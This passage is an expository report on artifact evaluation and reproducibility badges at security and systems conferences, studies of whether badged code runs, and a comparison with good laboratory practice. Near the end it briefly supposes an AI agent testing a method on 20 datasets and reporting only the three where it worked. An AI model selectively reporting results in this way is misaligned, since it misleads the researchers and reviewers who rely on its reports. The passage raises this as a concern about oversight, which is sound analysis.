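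NDSS had similar results in 2026. It accepted 265 papers, and secartifacts lists 114 evaluated artifacts, or 43% of the number of accepted papers. Seventy earned the Reproduced badge, which is 61% of the evaluated artifacts but, as at EuroSys, 26% of the accepted papers. Conferences often publish only the more flattering percentages. For NDSS 2024, secartifacts' *Results* reports that 86.7% of the artifacts submitted for the Reproduced badge received it, but that amounts to only 26 papers.

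### USENIX Security makes sharing compulsory

For its 2022 security conference, USENIX only encouraged authors to submit artifacts. In 2025 it introduced an open-science policy that required authors to share their artifacts in order to be published, unless they had a good reason not to. ReproDB's page on *USENIX Security* has data on the badges.

| Year | Artifacts | Available | Functional | Reproduced | Reproduced, as a share of artifacts |
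|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 114 | 107 | 98 | 65 | 57% |
| 2023 | 140 | 138 | 119 | 96 | 69% |
| 2024 | 142 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% |
| 2025 | 394 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% |
| 2026 (first cycle only) | 149 | 149 | 51 | 44 | 30% |

Between 2024 and 2025, the Reproduced rate fell from 70% to 38%, while the number of papers with the badge rose from 99 to 150. The rate fell because the 2024 count included only papers whose authors had volunteered, most of whom wanted all three badges, while the 2025 count also included papers whose authors had to share their material and wanted nothing further.

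The fall therefore seems to come mostly from authors not applying for the Functional badge, rather than from worse artifacts or stricter reviewers. The number of artifacts without that badge rose from 16 in 2024 to 190 in 2025. Some of those authors may have applied and failed, but the size of the jump suggests that most never applied. For every 100 artifacts that earned Functional, 79 earned Reproduced in 2024 and 74 in 2025, a small change for a committee with far more work.

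The 2026 row covers only the first of the year's two submission cycles. Its numbers match those in secartifacts' *Results* for early June 2026, before the committee was due to announce any badges for the second cycle, so the row can't show whether the annual total went up or down. Only about a third of the artifacts in the first cycle earned Functional, compared with just over half in 2025.

### How the USENIX policy works

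The 2026 rules apply from submission. USENIX requires an "Open Science" appendix that lists every artifact needed to evaluate the paper's contribution and explains how to get it. Authors must post the artifacts online in anonymized form so that referees can use them when judging the paper. This narrows the gap between what the referees and the artifact committee can examine.

The first phase begins after the referees accept a paper. Reviewers on the artifact committee check that everything the authors promised is in a permanent public archive, matches what they provided with the submission, and covers the paper's main contributions. USENIX recommends Zenodo and does not accept GitHub or personal websites. In the first cycle, most authors had one week to submit their artifacts after learning that their paper had been accepted. According to the secartifacts instructions, USENIX withdraws its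 acceptance of the paper if an artifact fails this check or arrives late.

Authors who cannot share something must explain why when they submit the paper, and the referees decide whether the reason is good enough. If it isn't, the authors must share the material or USENIX will withdraw the paper's acceptance. The rules mention licensing restrictions, non-disclosure agreements and ethical concerns, with interview transcripts and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) as examples. A valid reason for withholding one part does not cover the rest, so a group with a proprietary dataset must still publish its source code. Authors can place sensitive files in an archive that grants access on request, but USENIX will withdraw the acceptance if they restrict access to files that are not sensitive.

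The optional second phase, for the Functional and Reproduced badges, starts after the final papers are due. At least two reviewers examine each artifact, and reviewers and authors have about four weeks to discuss and fix problems. This schedule is close to the separation of deadlines that the EuroSys chairs want. But the badges arrive too late for the official version of the paper, so authors print them on the artifact appendix, which appears on the secartifacts website.

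The policy requires authors to publish their material but doesn't require anyone to run it. If a conference applied the same rule to agent-run experiments, it would get the code needed to re-run them. On the 2025 figures, though, about six in ten of the papers with artifacts would still have no reproduced results. To change that, the conference would have to make the second phase compulsory too, and find reviewers for it. D'Elia and colleagues report that conferences on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, already require tool papers to pass artifact evaluation.

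### Did the policy make more authors share?

ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* calls open-science mandates the most effective way to raise participation and credits the USENIX policy with more than doubling it in one year. For *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) wrote ArtiFinder, a program that finds links to artifacts in the PDFs of papers, and ran it on close to 9,000 papers published since 2000 at the four leading security conferences. Sharing rose steadily over that period, with large differences between subfields. However, recent policy changes did not consistently coincide with increases in sharing, though they did coincide with a clear move towards stable hosting services.

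The two findings are compatible because ReproDB counts artifacts that went through a committee, while ArtiFinder counts links in papers. If a group put its code on GitHub in 2023 and linked to it in the paper but did not apply for a badge, ArtiFinder would count it as sharing and ReproDB would not. Under the current rules, the same group would have to move its code to an archive such as Zenodo and show it to the committee, which would add an artifact to ReproDB without changing ArtiFinder's count.

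If many groups were in this position, the policy's main effect was to put code that was already public into permanent archives and have a committee check that it was complete. That would fit the shift in hosting that Vansteenhuyse and colleagues found. Archiving the code is an improvement, because owners can delete their GitHub repositories at any time, but a smaller one than the jump from 142 artifacts to 394 suggests.

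Participation can also grow without such a strict rule. The number of evaluated artifacts at NDSS rose from 38 in 2024 to 63 in 2025 and 114 in 2026, when fewer than half of the papers took part. Some of the growth may reflect a larger conference. IEEE S&P only "strongly encouraged" authors to share artifacts in 2026, and secartifacts lists 56 papers with Available badges for that year, 37 of which also earned Reproduced. It is therefore hard to tell how many of the additional artifacts at USENIX would have appeared anyway.

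### What machine learning conferences do instead

Some machine learning papers go through artifact evaluation because they are published at security conferences. The first-cycle list for USENIX Security 2026 includes two papers on membership inference, or working out whether a particular text was in a language model's training data. One studies attacks on tokenizers, the components that split text into pieces for the model, and has all three badges. The other studies attacks on fine-tuned models and has only the Available badge.

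D'Elia and colleagues write that machine learning venues, except MLSys, have no artifact evaluation. Instead, the main conferences mostly ask authors to describe how reproducible their work is.

NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, has authors complete a reproducibility checklist about their own paper. Reviewers consider the answers when they assess whether the work is reproducible, but authors do not have to release their code. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, compare this with the rules at other conferences. AAAI also has a checklist, and its assessment counts towards the decision on the paper. ICLR encourages a reproducibility statement but requires neither the statement nor the code. IJCAI does not ask for code if reviewers are satisfied they can judge reproducibility from the text. In 2026, CVPR introduced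 a compulsory form on which authors report the hardware they used, with optional questions about computing costs.

A checklist can make authors report details they might have left out, such as the settings of a training run, but reviewers still have to take the authors' word for them. López-Moreno and colleagues note that such policies do not guarantee that an independent group has run the experiments. They say verification is lacking partly because review periods are short and partly because many leading results come from industrial or institutional machines that most researchers can't use. If an agent ran the experiment and no person watched, the people who fill in the checklist may be repeating what the agent told them.

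The main independent check on machine learning papers is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. Joelle Pineau, a machine learning researcher, launched it at the ICLR conference in 2018. In the early editions, participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. Many were students, and a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around the challenge. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the most useful reports also tested specific claims in new settings and found where those claims stopped holding.

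The 2026 challenge is the first to be an official track at NeurIPS, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. Researchers must first get their study accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open peer review. The challenge's committee then briefly checks that the study suits the track. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, studies may confirm a result, reproduce part of it or fail to reproduce it. They must concern papers published since 2025 at leading venues. The call also invites work on AI tools that replicate papers and on the reproducibility of AI agents. Even for reproducibility studies, the organisers strongly recommend sharing code but do not require it.

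An artifact committee examines only what authors submit, so a group with a shaky result can stay away. In the challenge, outsiders choose which papers to test, and the authors cannot opt out. The outsiders also have far more time than the few weeks a committee gets, and journal referees check their work. But nobody is responsible for testing any given paper, so most papers may never be tested, and the results of the studies that do appear cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for the field.

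López-Moreno and colleagues propose combining the two systems by letting any research group reproduce a published paper and send a report to the journal or conference that published it. The report would name the claims it tested, compare the old and new results, and state the hardware, random seeds and acceptable tolerance. If the report passed peer review, the original paper would gain a badge linked to the new code. Participation would no longer depend on the original authors. However, partial attempts would earn no badge, which would give people little reason to report the claims that did not hold up.

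### Why do authors take part or decline?

The main obstacle is more likely the effort and risk of sharing artifacts than hostility to reproducibility. D'Elia and colleagues cite a survey of high-performance computing researchers in which only 15% thought that concerns about reproducibility were exaggerated. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (2020) reports that researchers regard sharing as a risky and poor use of effort with little personal reward. Some artifacts need maintenance, which is hard once the student who wrote the code has graduated. Authors also struggle to find free, permanent hosting for large amounts of data, and they lack shared standards for what a good artifact looks like.

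Privacy is another reason. One participant in that study refused to share interview data "as a rule" because sharing would conflict with the conditions set by the university's ethics board, and because somebody might re-identify the people in the data. Removing names does not eliminate this risk. At systems conferences, large organisations often publish papers about products they have run for years, and D'Elia and colleagues say that privacy, business interests and scale make the underlying material difficult to release. This difficulty is a major source of resistance to compulsory evaluation, and the EuroSys chairs would let such papers opt out.

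Some researchers also worry that if readers came to see papers without badges as bad papers, people might avoid subjects that are hard to reproduce, such as new hardware.

AI agents could reduce some of these barriers. An agent that writes the code for an experiment can also write the installation script and the instructions, which is much of the work that discourages people from taking part. But it can't make a confidential dataset public or give reviewers a cluster of GPUs.

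Authors get recognition for their effort. ACM SIGMOD advertises successful papers on DBworld, a mailing list for database researchers, and gives a Best Artifact Award to up to three papers a year. EuroSys and USENIX Security also give awards. Most participants will not win one, so the benefit to them depends on whether evaluation brings their work more attention.

The first attempt to measure this, *Artifact Evaluation: Is it a Real Incentive?* (Childers and Chrysanthis, 2017), compared citations for papers from conferences that had used artifact evaluation between 2013 and 2016, when about 40% of authors took part. Papers that had passed evaluation had more citations on average than the rest. In yearly figures for three programming conferences, the evaluated papers were ahead in nine of eleven comparisons. At ECOOP 2013, for example, evaluated papers averaged 22.25 citations and the others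 15.67, but at OOPSLA the same year evaluated papers averaged 22.50 and the others 28.06.

The evidence that artifact evaluation increases citations is weak, as Childers and Chrysanthis acknowledge. The widest citation gap, at the PLDI conference in 2014, was due to one very influential paper. The comparison group mixed papers that had failed evaluation with papers that had never entered. Researchers who volunteer may also already be more active or better known, in which case their papers would have attracted more citations even without a badge. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a later study that found no general link between artifact evaluation and visibility. It did find that artifacts with the Available badge were more likely to remain accessible in the long term, which benefits readers more than authors.

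Download figures suggest that most artifacts get little attention. When the EuroSys chairs collected data from Zenodo in 2025, the median artifact from 2022 had 12 downloads and the median from 2023 had 14. A few tools get much of the interest. Of the 377 GitHub repositories that ReproDB tracks for USENIX Security, the top five have 31% of the stars (users' bookmarks).

ReproDB's maintainers also searched OpenAlex, an index of academic publications, for citations of 782 artifact DOIs and found 43 apparent ones. Of these, 36 were citations of the paper, which the index had confused with the artifact because the titles matched. Six came from the artifact's own authors, and the maintainers could not resolve the last one, so they found no confirmed citation by an outsider. Researchers who build on an artifact may cite only the paper, but an author who spends weeks on packaging can expect almost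 no separate credit for it in a citation index.

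## Do badged artifacts run when outsiders try them?

Many badged artifacts do not run when outsiders try them. Researchers outside the original committees tried artifacts that held a badge for reproduced results, and got 14 of 22 to run in one study and 43 of 97 in another. Artifacts that no committee had reviewed did much worse, though some of that gap probably comes from which authors choose to apply for review.

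### How many artifacts run at all?

The two largest tests come from a group at the University of Florida. The first, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), covers 744 papers published by USENIX Security, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS between 2013 and 2022. Each paper involved training a machine learning model and reported how well it performed. The group chose machine learning partly because it needs less specialised equipment than subjects such as wireless security, which gave outsiders the best chance of getting the code to work. They found code for 298 of the papers (40%), sometimes only after searching the authors' websites.

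They then followed each artifact's instructions. If the code did not run straight away, they spent up to an hour setting it up and debugging it, and they stopped any training after ten hours. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. A second person reviewed every outcome, and the group kept the most favourable one. Even so, only 44% of the artifacts ran. About 20% gave the published results, 4% gave different ones, and the rest ran but lacked a file, a setting or an output that the comparison needed. (The paper also gives 42% for the share that ran, and the counts in its chart add up to 302 artifacts instead of 298, so these percentages may be off by a point or two.)

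In 57% of the artifacts, the output did not correspond to the paper's claims. One paper claimed a performance gain, but its experiment code's only output was "DONE!". Such code may be useful to build on, but nobody can use it to check a results table.

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, then examined 2,009 papers on all kinds of security research, published between 2013 and 2023 at four other conferences (ACSAC, WiSec, Euro S&P and AsiaCCS). They kept the one-hour limit on debugging, allowed ten hours for training or installing large packages, and widened the tolerance to 10%. They found artifacts for 579 papers, or 29%.

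Of the artifacts the group tried, 35% ran, 22% as supplied and 13% after small edits. Another 51% still did not run after an hour of debugging. The rest needed equipment or a licence the group lacked, or were still running after ten hours. Among machine learning artifacts, 39% ran.

These percentages fit the 489 artifacts in the paper's chart, not all 579. The headline figure, that 10% of all papers provide code that runs, seems to be calculated as if the missing 90 ran at the same rate. Counting only the 177 artifacts that the chart shows running gives 9%. In 78 papers, or 3.9%, the artifact both ran and included the experiments behind at least some of the paper's results.

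### Do badges pick out the artifacts that run?

ACSAC, an applied security conference, and WiSec, a wireless and mobile security conference, set up artifact committees in 2017, three years before USENIX Security did. This let Olszewski and colleagues sort the two conferences' artifacts by badge. The percentages below come from their chart for 2017 to 2023.

| Badge | Ran | Did not run | Lacked equipment, licence or time |
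|---|---|---|---|
| Never submitted to the committee | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| Available (20 artifacts) | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Functional (140) | 53% | 36% | 12% |
| Reproduced (22) | 64% | 27% | 9% |

The badges are informative, since artifacts with the Functional badge ran more than three times as often as those never submitted to the committee. But the Functional badge is supposed to mean that the software runs, and more than a third of the artifacts that had it did not run.

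The paper's text and chart differ slightly. In the text, the percentages for the Functional badge add up to 110%, and those for the Reproduced badge fit 21 artifacts with five failures, while the chart fits 22 artifacts with six failures. By either count, about a quarter of the artifacts with a Reproduced badge did not run.

Some of these artifacts depended on datasets that the authors had not released, sometimes to protect users' privacy. For others, the public version did not match the badge. One paper held all three badges, but its online artifact produced only supplementary figures that had no bearing on the main claims. Another artifact with the Available badge was a link to an empty GitHub repository.

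In the earlier study, Olszewski and colleagues also repeated the committee's procedure on 19 artifacts from USENIX Security 2022, following the authors' instructions for reviewers. They agreed with the badges on 15. Most disagreements arose because the committee had access to files that the public did not, or because software packages had changed since the evaluation.

Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested 97 artifacts, all with the highest level of badge, from ACSAC and the privacy conference PETS. Some were from 2020 and the others from a recent year. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, describes the procedure. The team acted as researchers who wanted to build on the work, did not contact the authors, and generally allowed an hour for each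 artifact. When something broke, they searched online and used AI tools to look for a fix.

| Stage | Artifacts remaining |
|---|---|
| Held a badge for reproduced results | 97 |
| Team could find it, with its essential parts | 85 |
| Needed only widely available hardware and software | 62 |
| Installed and ran within an hour | 43 |
| Took less than ten minutes of active effort | 23 |

The total behind the 44% success rate includes 23 artifacts that the team had no fair chance to try because they needed unusual resources. Without them, 43 of 74 ran, or 58%. The same adjustment to the 22 artifacts in the Florida study gives 14 of 20, or 70%. Both samples are small and draw on ACSAC, but together they suggest that an outsider with ordinary equipment and an hour can run about six in ten of the artifacts with the highest badge.

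Papers about language models in software engineering did worse. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 such papers from the 2024 ICSE and ASE conferences. Fifteen held the Reusable badge (another passage in the paper gives 16). A year after the evaluation, about half of these fell short of ACM's requirements. Four artifacts were incomplete, three did not work and one had inadequate instructions.

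### Does evaluation improve the code, or do better-prepared authors apply?

Comparing badged and unbadged artifacts can't show that the committees made badged code more likely to run. Groups that keep their code in good order are more likely to apply, because they have less work to do for an evaluation and more reason to expect a badge. Their code would also have been more likely to run without a committee.

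The 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues tested whether more papers made their code available after 2020, when USENIX Security introduced its committee. They shuffled the data at random 10,000 times, and about 7% of the shuffles produced a larger difference than the real one (p = 0.068), so the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People often cite the study as evidence that committees have no effect, but this test covered only code availability.

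The test measured whether authors published code, not whether the code ran. It also pooled all four conferences, but only USENIX Security had a committee during the period studied, so the other three would have diluted any effect there. The paper concludes that it must "accept" the hypothesis of no difference, while Olszewski (2024), in *Well, It Worked on My Computer*, a talk on the same results, more accurately says "fail to reject". With a p-value of 0.068, there could still be a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect. However, the much larger count by Vansteenhuyse and colleagues showed no consistent rise in sharing either.

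In the 2023 study, USENIX artifacts that went through the committee ran more often than those that did not, but there were too few for a statistical test. The 2025 study had enough artifacts to test the difference at two conferences. At ACSAC, artifacts that went through the committee ran more often than the rest, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec, the interval was −18 to 27 points, so the data are consistent with a benefit, no effect or some harm.

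Olszewski and colleagues think the two conferences' procedures explain the contrast. WiSec's authors submitted a virtual machine, a README file and a script to regenerate each item in the paper. The committee tried to reproduce the results and told the authors the outcome. ACSAC's evaluation was a month-long exchange in which reviewers reported problems and authors had several optional chances to fix the artifact. ACSAC also asked for a container (a package containing the software and everything it needs to run), a guide linking parts of the artifact to sections of the paper, and an estimate of how long each part would take.

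This explanation is plausible, because if a reviewer finds a missing file and the author adds it, everyone who later downloads the artifact benefits. A committee that only delivers a verdict doesn't improve the artifact. Reviewers and authors at EuroSys interact in much the same way as those at ACSAC.

But the statistics don't show that ACSAC's committee did better than WiSec's, since the two intervals overlap from 7 to 27 points. The midpoints of the intervals are benefits of about 30 points for ACSAC and 5 for WiSec. Combining the two in the standard way gives a difference of 26 points, with an interval from about −7 to 59. That interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

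Equipment may also explain some of it. An artifact built for a software-defined radio won't run on a server without one, however good the artifact is and whatever the committee did to improve it. In the paper's chart, 18 of the 64 WiSec artifacts (28%) needed hardware or licences that the group lacked, compared with 22 of 216 (10%) at ACSAC.

Self-selection could also explain why there was a gap at ACSAC but not at WiSec. Participation was voluntary at both conferences, but the rates were very different. Between 2017 and 2023, 79% of ACSAC's artifacts went through the committee, and over 90% did in the last two years. At WiSec the figure was 58%. When nearly all authors apply, the few who don't may well be those who know their code is in bad shape, which would make the evaluated artifacts look good by comparison. At WiSec, many authors with decent code may not have bothered to apply. From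 2017 to 2019, its website announced the evaluation near the bottom of a menu, under "Replicable Label".

Authors also choose which badge to seek, and *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (2021) notes that most artifacts receive the badges requested. The difference between Functional and Reproduced may therefore partly reflect what authors asked for. In the 2025 study, Olszewski and colleagues reproduced every claim of one ACSAC paper on attacks against secure processors, although it held only the Functional badge. They suspect its authors never applied for the higher one.

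A conference could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing which willing authors get a full evaluation, then having outsiders try all the artifacts a few years later. None of these studies had that design. Compulsory evaluation would also help, because authors could not opt out, but the USENIX policy requires it only for the Available badge.

### How soon do artifacts stop working?

All these studies came after the original evaluation, some by several years, so an artifact may have worked for the committee and stopped working later. Ballon reports that three of the artifacts in the Mirkovic study had worked during the evaluation but were unusable four months later.

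The simplest reason an artifact won't run is a broken link. In *The goals of artifact evaluation*, Jancar checked the links to evaluated artifacts at several security conferences. At USENIX Security, two of 828 links from 2020 to 2025 were broken. At ACSAC, 34 of 288 links from 2017 to 2025 were broken, including 16 of the 53 from 2024. Age cannot be the main cause, since all 19 ACSAC links from 2019 still worked. Jancar blames ACSAC for accepting almost any link with a promise to keep it online. Some authors linked to personal websites, and others to a service that hides authors' names during peer review and was never meant for permanent storage.

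Artifacts also become unavailable in software engineering. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) reports that up to about a third of artifacts for 2017 were inaccessible, with far more broken links on personal websites and temporary drives than on GitHub or Zenodo. It recommends that the community recheck valuable artifacts regularly, because one check before the conference is not enough.

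A permanent archive solves only this part of the problem, because research code relies on other people's software, which keeps changing. In the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues found repositories from as late as 2022 that needed a version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, that the standard installer no longer supplied. Packaging and dependencies were the most common obstacle they found. Authors can reduce the risk by recording the exact version of everything the code uses or by supplying a container, though several containers in the 2025 study failed to build.

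Many badged papers lack these precautions. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for "reproducibility smells". These are signs that others will struggle to repeat the work, such as missing scripts, unclear licences and unspecified versions of models or libraries. Only 63 of the papers held a badge, 46 of them from 2024 and 2025. The paper's tables allow a comparison for those two years.

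| Papers from 2024 and 2025 | With a badge (46) | Without a badge (246) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, incomplete or unrunnable code | 15% | 30% |
| Missing or vague version information | 48% | 39% |

Badged papers were half as likely as unbadged ones to have faulty or missing code, which committees look for. They were no better at recording versions, an omission that matters little during the evaluation but becomes important two years later. Their slightly higher rate of missing versions may only mean that they gave inspectors more files to find fault with.

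Siddiq and colleagues also write that over 40% of the "functional" artifacts from these two years "fail within months". They read the repositories and papers but did not run the code, so the figure is better understood as the share of these artifacts with faults that make such a failure likely.

Experiments can also depend on things outside the software. One paper on cookie consent, which won an artifact award at USENIX Security in 2022, included a trained model that gave Olszewski and his colleagues the exact published results. Its data came from crawling the web, and when they repeated the crawl, some of the sites had gone. They therefore collected less data, and a model retrained on it gave only similar results. The problem is harder for papers that use commercial language models, because providers can withdraw the models. Of the 18 artifacts that Angermeir and colleagues tried to run,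 five relied on models that had since been withdrawn, which debugging could not fix.

Decay doesn't explain all the failures, though. Four of the artifacts with the Reusable badge in that study were incomplete, and changes to a library don't remove files from an archive. A preliminary check suggested that most of the artifacts had not changed since the 2024 conferences. Angermeir and colleagues decline to blame the reviewers, because the individual evaluations are not public and the committee may have seen files that the authors never released. But if those four artifacts were already incomplete when the committee saw them, the reviewers missed the problem.

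In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) propose that artifacts stay open to updates after publication and run on shared public infrastructure. Other researchers could repair them and add new versions, while the archive would preserve the original. This would suit people who want to build on a tool, but a repaired artifact is less straightforward as evidence for the published result, because it is no longer quite the program that produced the numbers. Somebody would have to check that the repair left the experiment unchanged.

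### What does a failed run show?

A program that will not start gives no evidence about whether the published result is true. In the chart from the 2023 study, the outsiders could compare results for 70 artifacts, of which 59 matched and 11 differed. Olszewski and colleagues had evidence against the published numbers in about 4% of the artifacts, although more than half did not run. Some of those 11 mismatches may not reflect errors in the published results, since the group stopped training at ten hours and few artifacts fixed the split between training and test data. The match rate of 84% may not hold for the artifacts that failed, because authors who package their experiments well may also have run them more carefully.

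The one-hour limit makes the failure rates higher than a determined user would see. Collberg and Proebsting got many more systems to build once they dropped their own time limit. But *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that only 40 of 100 artifacts from ICSE papers published between 2015 and 2024 were fully executable, even after about 650 person-hours of work, or six and a half hours per artifact.

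Results can be hard to interpret even when the code runs. Angermeir and colleagues got five language-model studies to run and repeated most of them 30 times, but fully reproduced none and partly reproduced two. Three of the five had passed artifact evaluation, and only one of those three was partly reproduced. The largest gap between reported and repeated results was in a badged study of how well models translate code between programming languages. It reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, but Angermeir and colleagues never got above 56% in 15 repetitions.

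That result may not refute the original paper, which named GPT-4 but not the version used. Without the version, nobody can now tell from the artifact whether the authors made a mistake or used a version that was better at the task. In the same study, a system for parsing log files, whose paper had recorded its model version, gave the published values, within the range of repeated runs, in 25 of 32 comparisons.

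A conference that used re-execution to check agent-run experiments would have to decide how to treat code that does not run. Treating a failure as neutral is fair for a 2017 paper, whose software has had years to decay, but it would be a poor rule for an experiment that an agent finished last week. The original environment should still exist, and the conference can ask whoever submits the work to repair the package before anyone relies on the result. If failures counted as neutral, a false result would be harder to catch when its code was broken than when it worked.

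## How does a badge differ from a signature under good laboratory practice?

A signature under good laboratory practice (GLP) makes a named person responsible for a study, while a Results Reproduced badge shows that a re-run matched the paper's main results. GLP requires records that would let an inspector reconstruct the study, but it does not require anyone to repeat the experiment. No badge names a person who must answer for the result if it turns out to be wrong.

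### Who signs what?

In the United States, GLP is a regulation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022) covers laboratory safety studies, such as tests of whether a drug harms rats, that support an application for a research or marketing permit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted similar principles in 1981 and revised them in 1997.

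Each study has a study director, whom the FDA (2016) calls "the single point of study control". The study officially begins when the director signs the protocol, or written plan, and ends when the director signs the final report. Under the OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998), the signature on the final report shows that the director accepts responsibility for the validity of the data. The FDA does not specify what that signature means.

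Scientists also sign reports on their own parts of the work, and anyone who records a measurement by hand must date the entry and sign or initial it. The FDA's *Records and Reports*, a comparison of American and OECD rules, shows that the US Environmental Protection Agency goes further by requiring a signed report from each person who analysed the data afterwards at the request of the laboratory or the sponsor (the company that commissioned or submitted the study).

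A quality assurance unit inspects the study while it is in progress. The laboratory's own management appoints the unit's staff, but they may not take part in the studies they inspect. They check that the final report matches the raw data, and they sign a statement giving the dates of their inspections and of their reports to management and the study director. In the OECD's version, the statement also confirms that the report matches the data.

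The FDA's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) sets the rules for signing on a computer. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The meaning matters because signing as an author makes a different promise from signing as a reviewer. Each signature must belong to one individual, whose identity the organisation has verified. The organisation must also have written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign.

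An AI agent could not sign on these terms. A cryptographic key could help show that nobody had altered the agent's logs, but no individual would be accepting responsibility for them.

### Does GLP require anyone to repeat the study?

Neither the FDA nor the OECD requires a study to be repeated, and one purpose of the OECD principles is to avoid "duplicative testing". Under the OECD system for mutual acceptance of data, a participating country must accept safety data from another if the laboratory followed GLP and the OECD's test guidelines. The European Union gives two reasons for avoiding duplication in its GLP directive: repeating tests because laboratories in different countries work differently wastes resources, and protecting animals requires limiting the number of experiments on them.

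ACM takes the opposite position, writing in its training material for peer reviewers that an experimental result is not fully established unless it can be independently reproduced. The two positions suit different kinds of experiment. Repeating a toxicology study means dosing another group of animals, while repeating a computation may need only a computer and some time.

GLP relies on reconstruction, or using the records to work out what happened. The FDA defines raw data as the original records "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report". Suppose a report gives the average liver weight of the treated rats as 12.4 grams. An inspector can look up each weight in the archive, see who recorded it and when, check any corrections and recalculate the average. This could reveal a typing error or a rat missing from the total, but the inspector takes no new measurements. If a technician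 invented the weights and recorded them properly, the report could still match the records.

GLP is meant to prevent bad measurements by requiring calibrated equipment, trained staff and written procedures. Government inspectors then check the paperwork. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* lists four kinds of inspection, including a data audit, in which inspectors compare a final report with its raw data.

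Such comparisons do find problems. Smith, Rhodes and Cottrell, three veterinarians, presented the FDA's findings on animal drug studies. The first problem on their list was reports that did not fully and accurately reflect the raw data. The second was notes that staff wrote weeks or months after the event to show that they had followed the protocol. The list combines GLP studies with clinical studies, which follow different rules, so it can't show how often signed GLP reports have these faults. Still, a signature does not guarantee that anyone carefully compared the report with the data.

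GLP comes closest to re-execution when one pathologist re-reads another's tissue slides. According to the OECD's FAQ, this review can happen during the study or afterwards. If a later review produces significantly different findings, the final report should describe how the laboratory handled the disagreement. The second pathologist repeats the interpretation but not the experiment. The equivalent in machine learning would be to score a saved model again without retraining it.

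The line between reconstruction and re-execution is less clear in machine learning than in toxicology. In a rat study, the data come from people observing animals, and a computer cannot repeat those observations. In many machine learning experiments, nearly everything after the dataset is collected is computation.

In an August 2026 answer about databases, the OECD wrote that laboratories must be able to show that all the processing behind derived data "can be fully reconstructed". If a laboratory treated a model's accuracy score as derived data, it would need to keep the code, data and settings, which is most of what a re-run requires. It would still only have to show that someone could retrace the computation, and nobody would have to do so.

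### What does each check do?

A check can name someone responsible for the work, preserve a record of it, or test the result, but no signature, inspection or badge does all three.

| | Names somebody who answers | Preserves a record | Tests the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study director's signature | yes | no, though the director must see that the records are archived | no |
| Quality assurance inspection | names the inspector, who answers for the inspection only | adds inspection records | no, but checks the report against the raw data |
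| GLP archive | names an archivist | yes | no |
| Artifacts Available | no | yes | no |
| Artifacts Functional | no | no, since the artifact can stay private | only whether the software runs |
| Results Reproduced | no | not by itself | yes, for the main results |

A GLP archive contains much more than a typical artifact. It holds the raw data, protocol and final report, and the laboratory must also keep its inspection records, staff training records and old versions of its written procedures. But only authorised people may enter the archive, and the FDA sometimes lets laboratories discard records after two years. An artifact on Zenodo is public and should stay there permanently.

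The quality assurance unit also keeps a master schedule, a list of all the laboratory's non-clinical studies with the director and status of each. An inspector can therefore ask what became of a study that never produced a report. Artifact committees have no such list. If an agent tested a method on 20 datasets and reported only the three where it worked, the committee would receive a package covering only those three. A master schedule might not reveal the omission either, because it lists studies, not runs, but a protocol signed in advance would reveal it if the protocol named all 20 datasets.

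The two systems also differ in who does the checking, when, and what happens after a failure.

| | GLP signatures and inspections | Badges |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The study director, the laboratory's quality assurance unit and government inspectors | Volunteers, usually two to four per artifact |
| What they check | Whether staff followed the protocol and the report matches the raw data | Whether the material is archived, whether it runs or whether it gives the main results |
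| When | From the protocol to the final report, with government inspections during or after the study | Usually in the weeks after a paper's acceptance |
| Independence | Quality assurance staff are separate from the study but work for the laboratory, while government inspectors are outsiders | Reviewers are outsiders, but authors choose the claims and sometimes provide the machine |
| Coverage | All non-clinical safety studies that support an application, but not exploratory research | Mostly papers whose authors volunteer, and often only some of their experiments |
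| Sanction | The regulator can reject the study, disqualify the laboratory or go to court | Usually just no badge, though USENIX Security can withdraw a paper's acceptance if authors don't share their material |
| Cost | Permanent staff, archives, training and inspections | Packaging by authors, computing, and often 10 to 20 hours per reviewer |

GLP sanctions are much stronger. The FDA can refuse to consider a study that did not comply with the rules. It can also disqualify the whole laboratory if the violations affected the validity of its studies and milder measures have not worked or probably would not. The laboratory has a right to a hearing first. After disqualification, the FDA may presume that the laboratory's other studies, including earlier ones, are unacceptable, and require the company relying on them to show otherwise.

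A company also can't hide an unwelcome result by having the study excluded, because the FDA's refusal to consider a study doesn't remove any legal duty the company already had to submit the results. By contrast, authors whose artifact fails evaluation at a conference usually don't have to disclose the failure.

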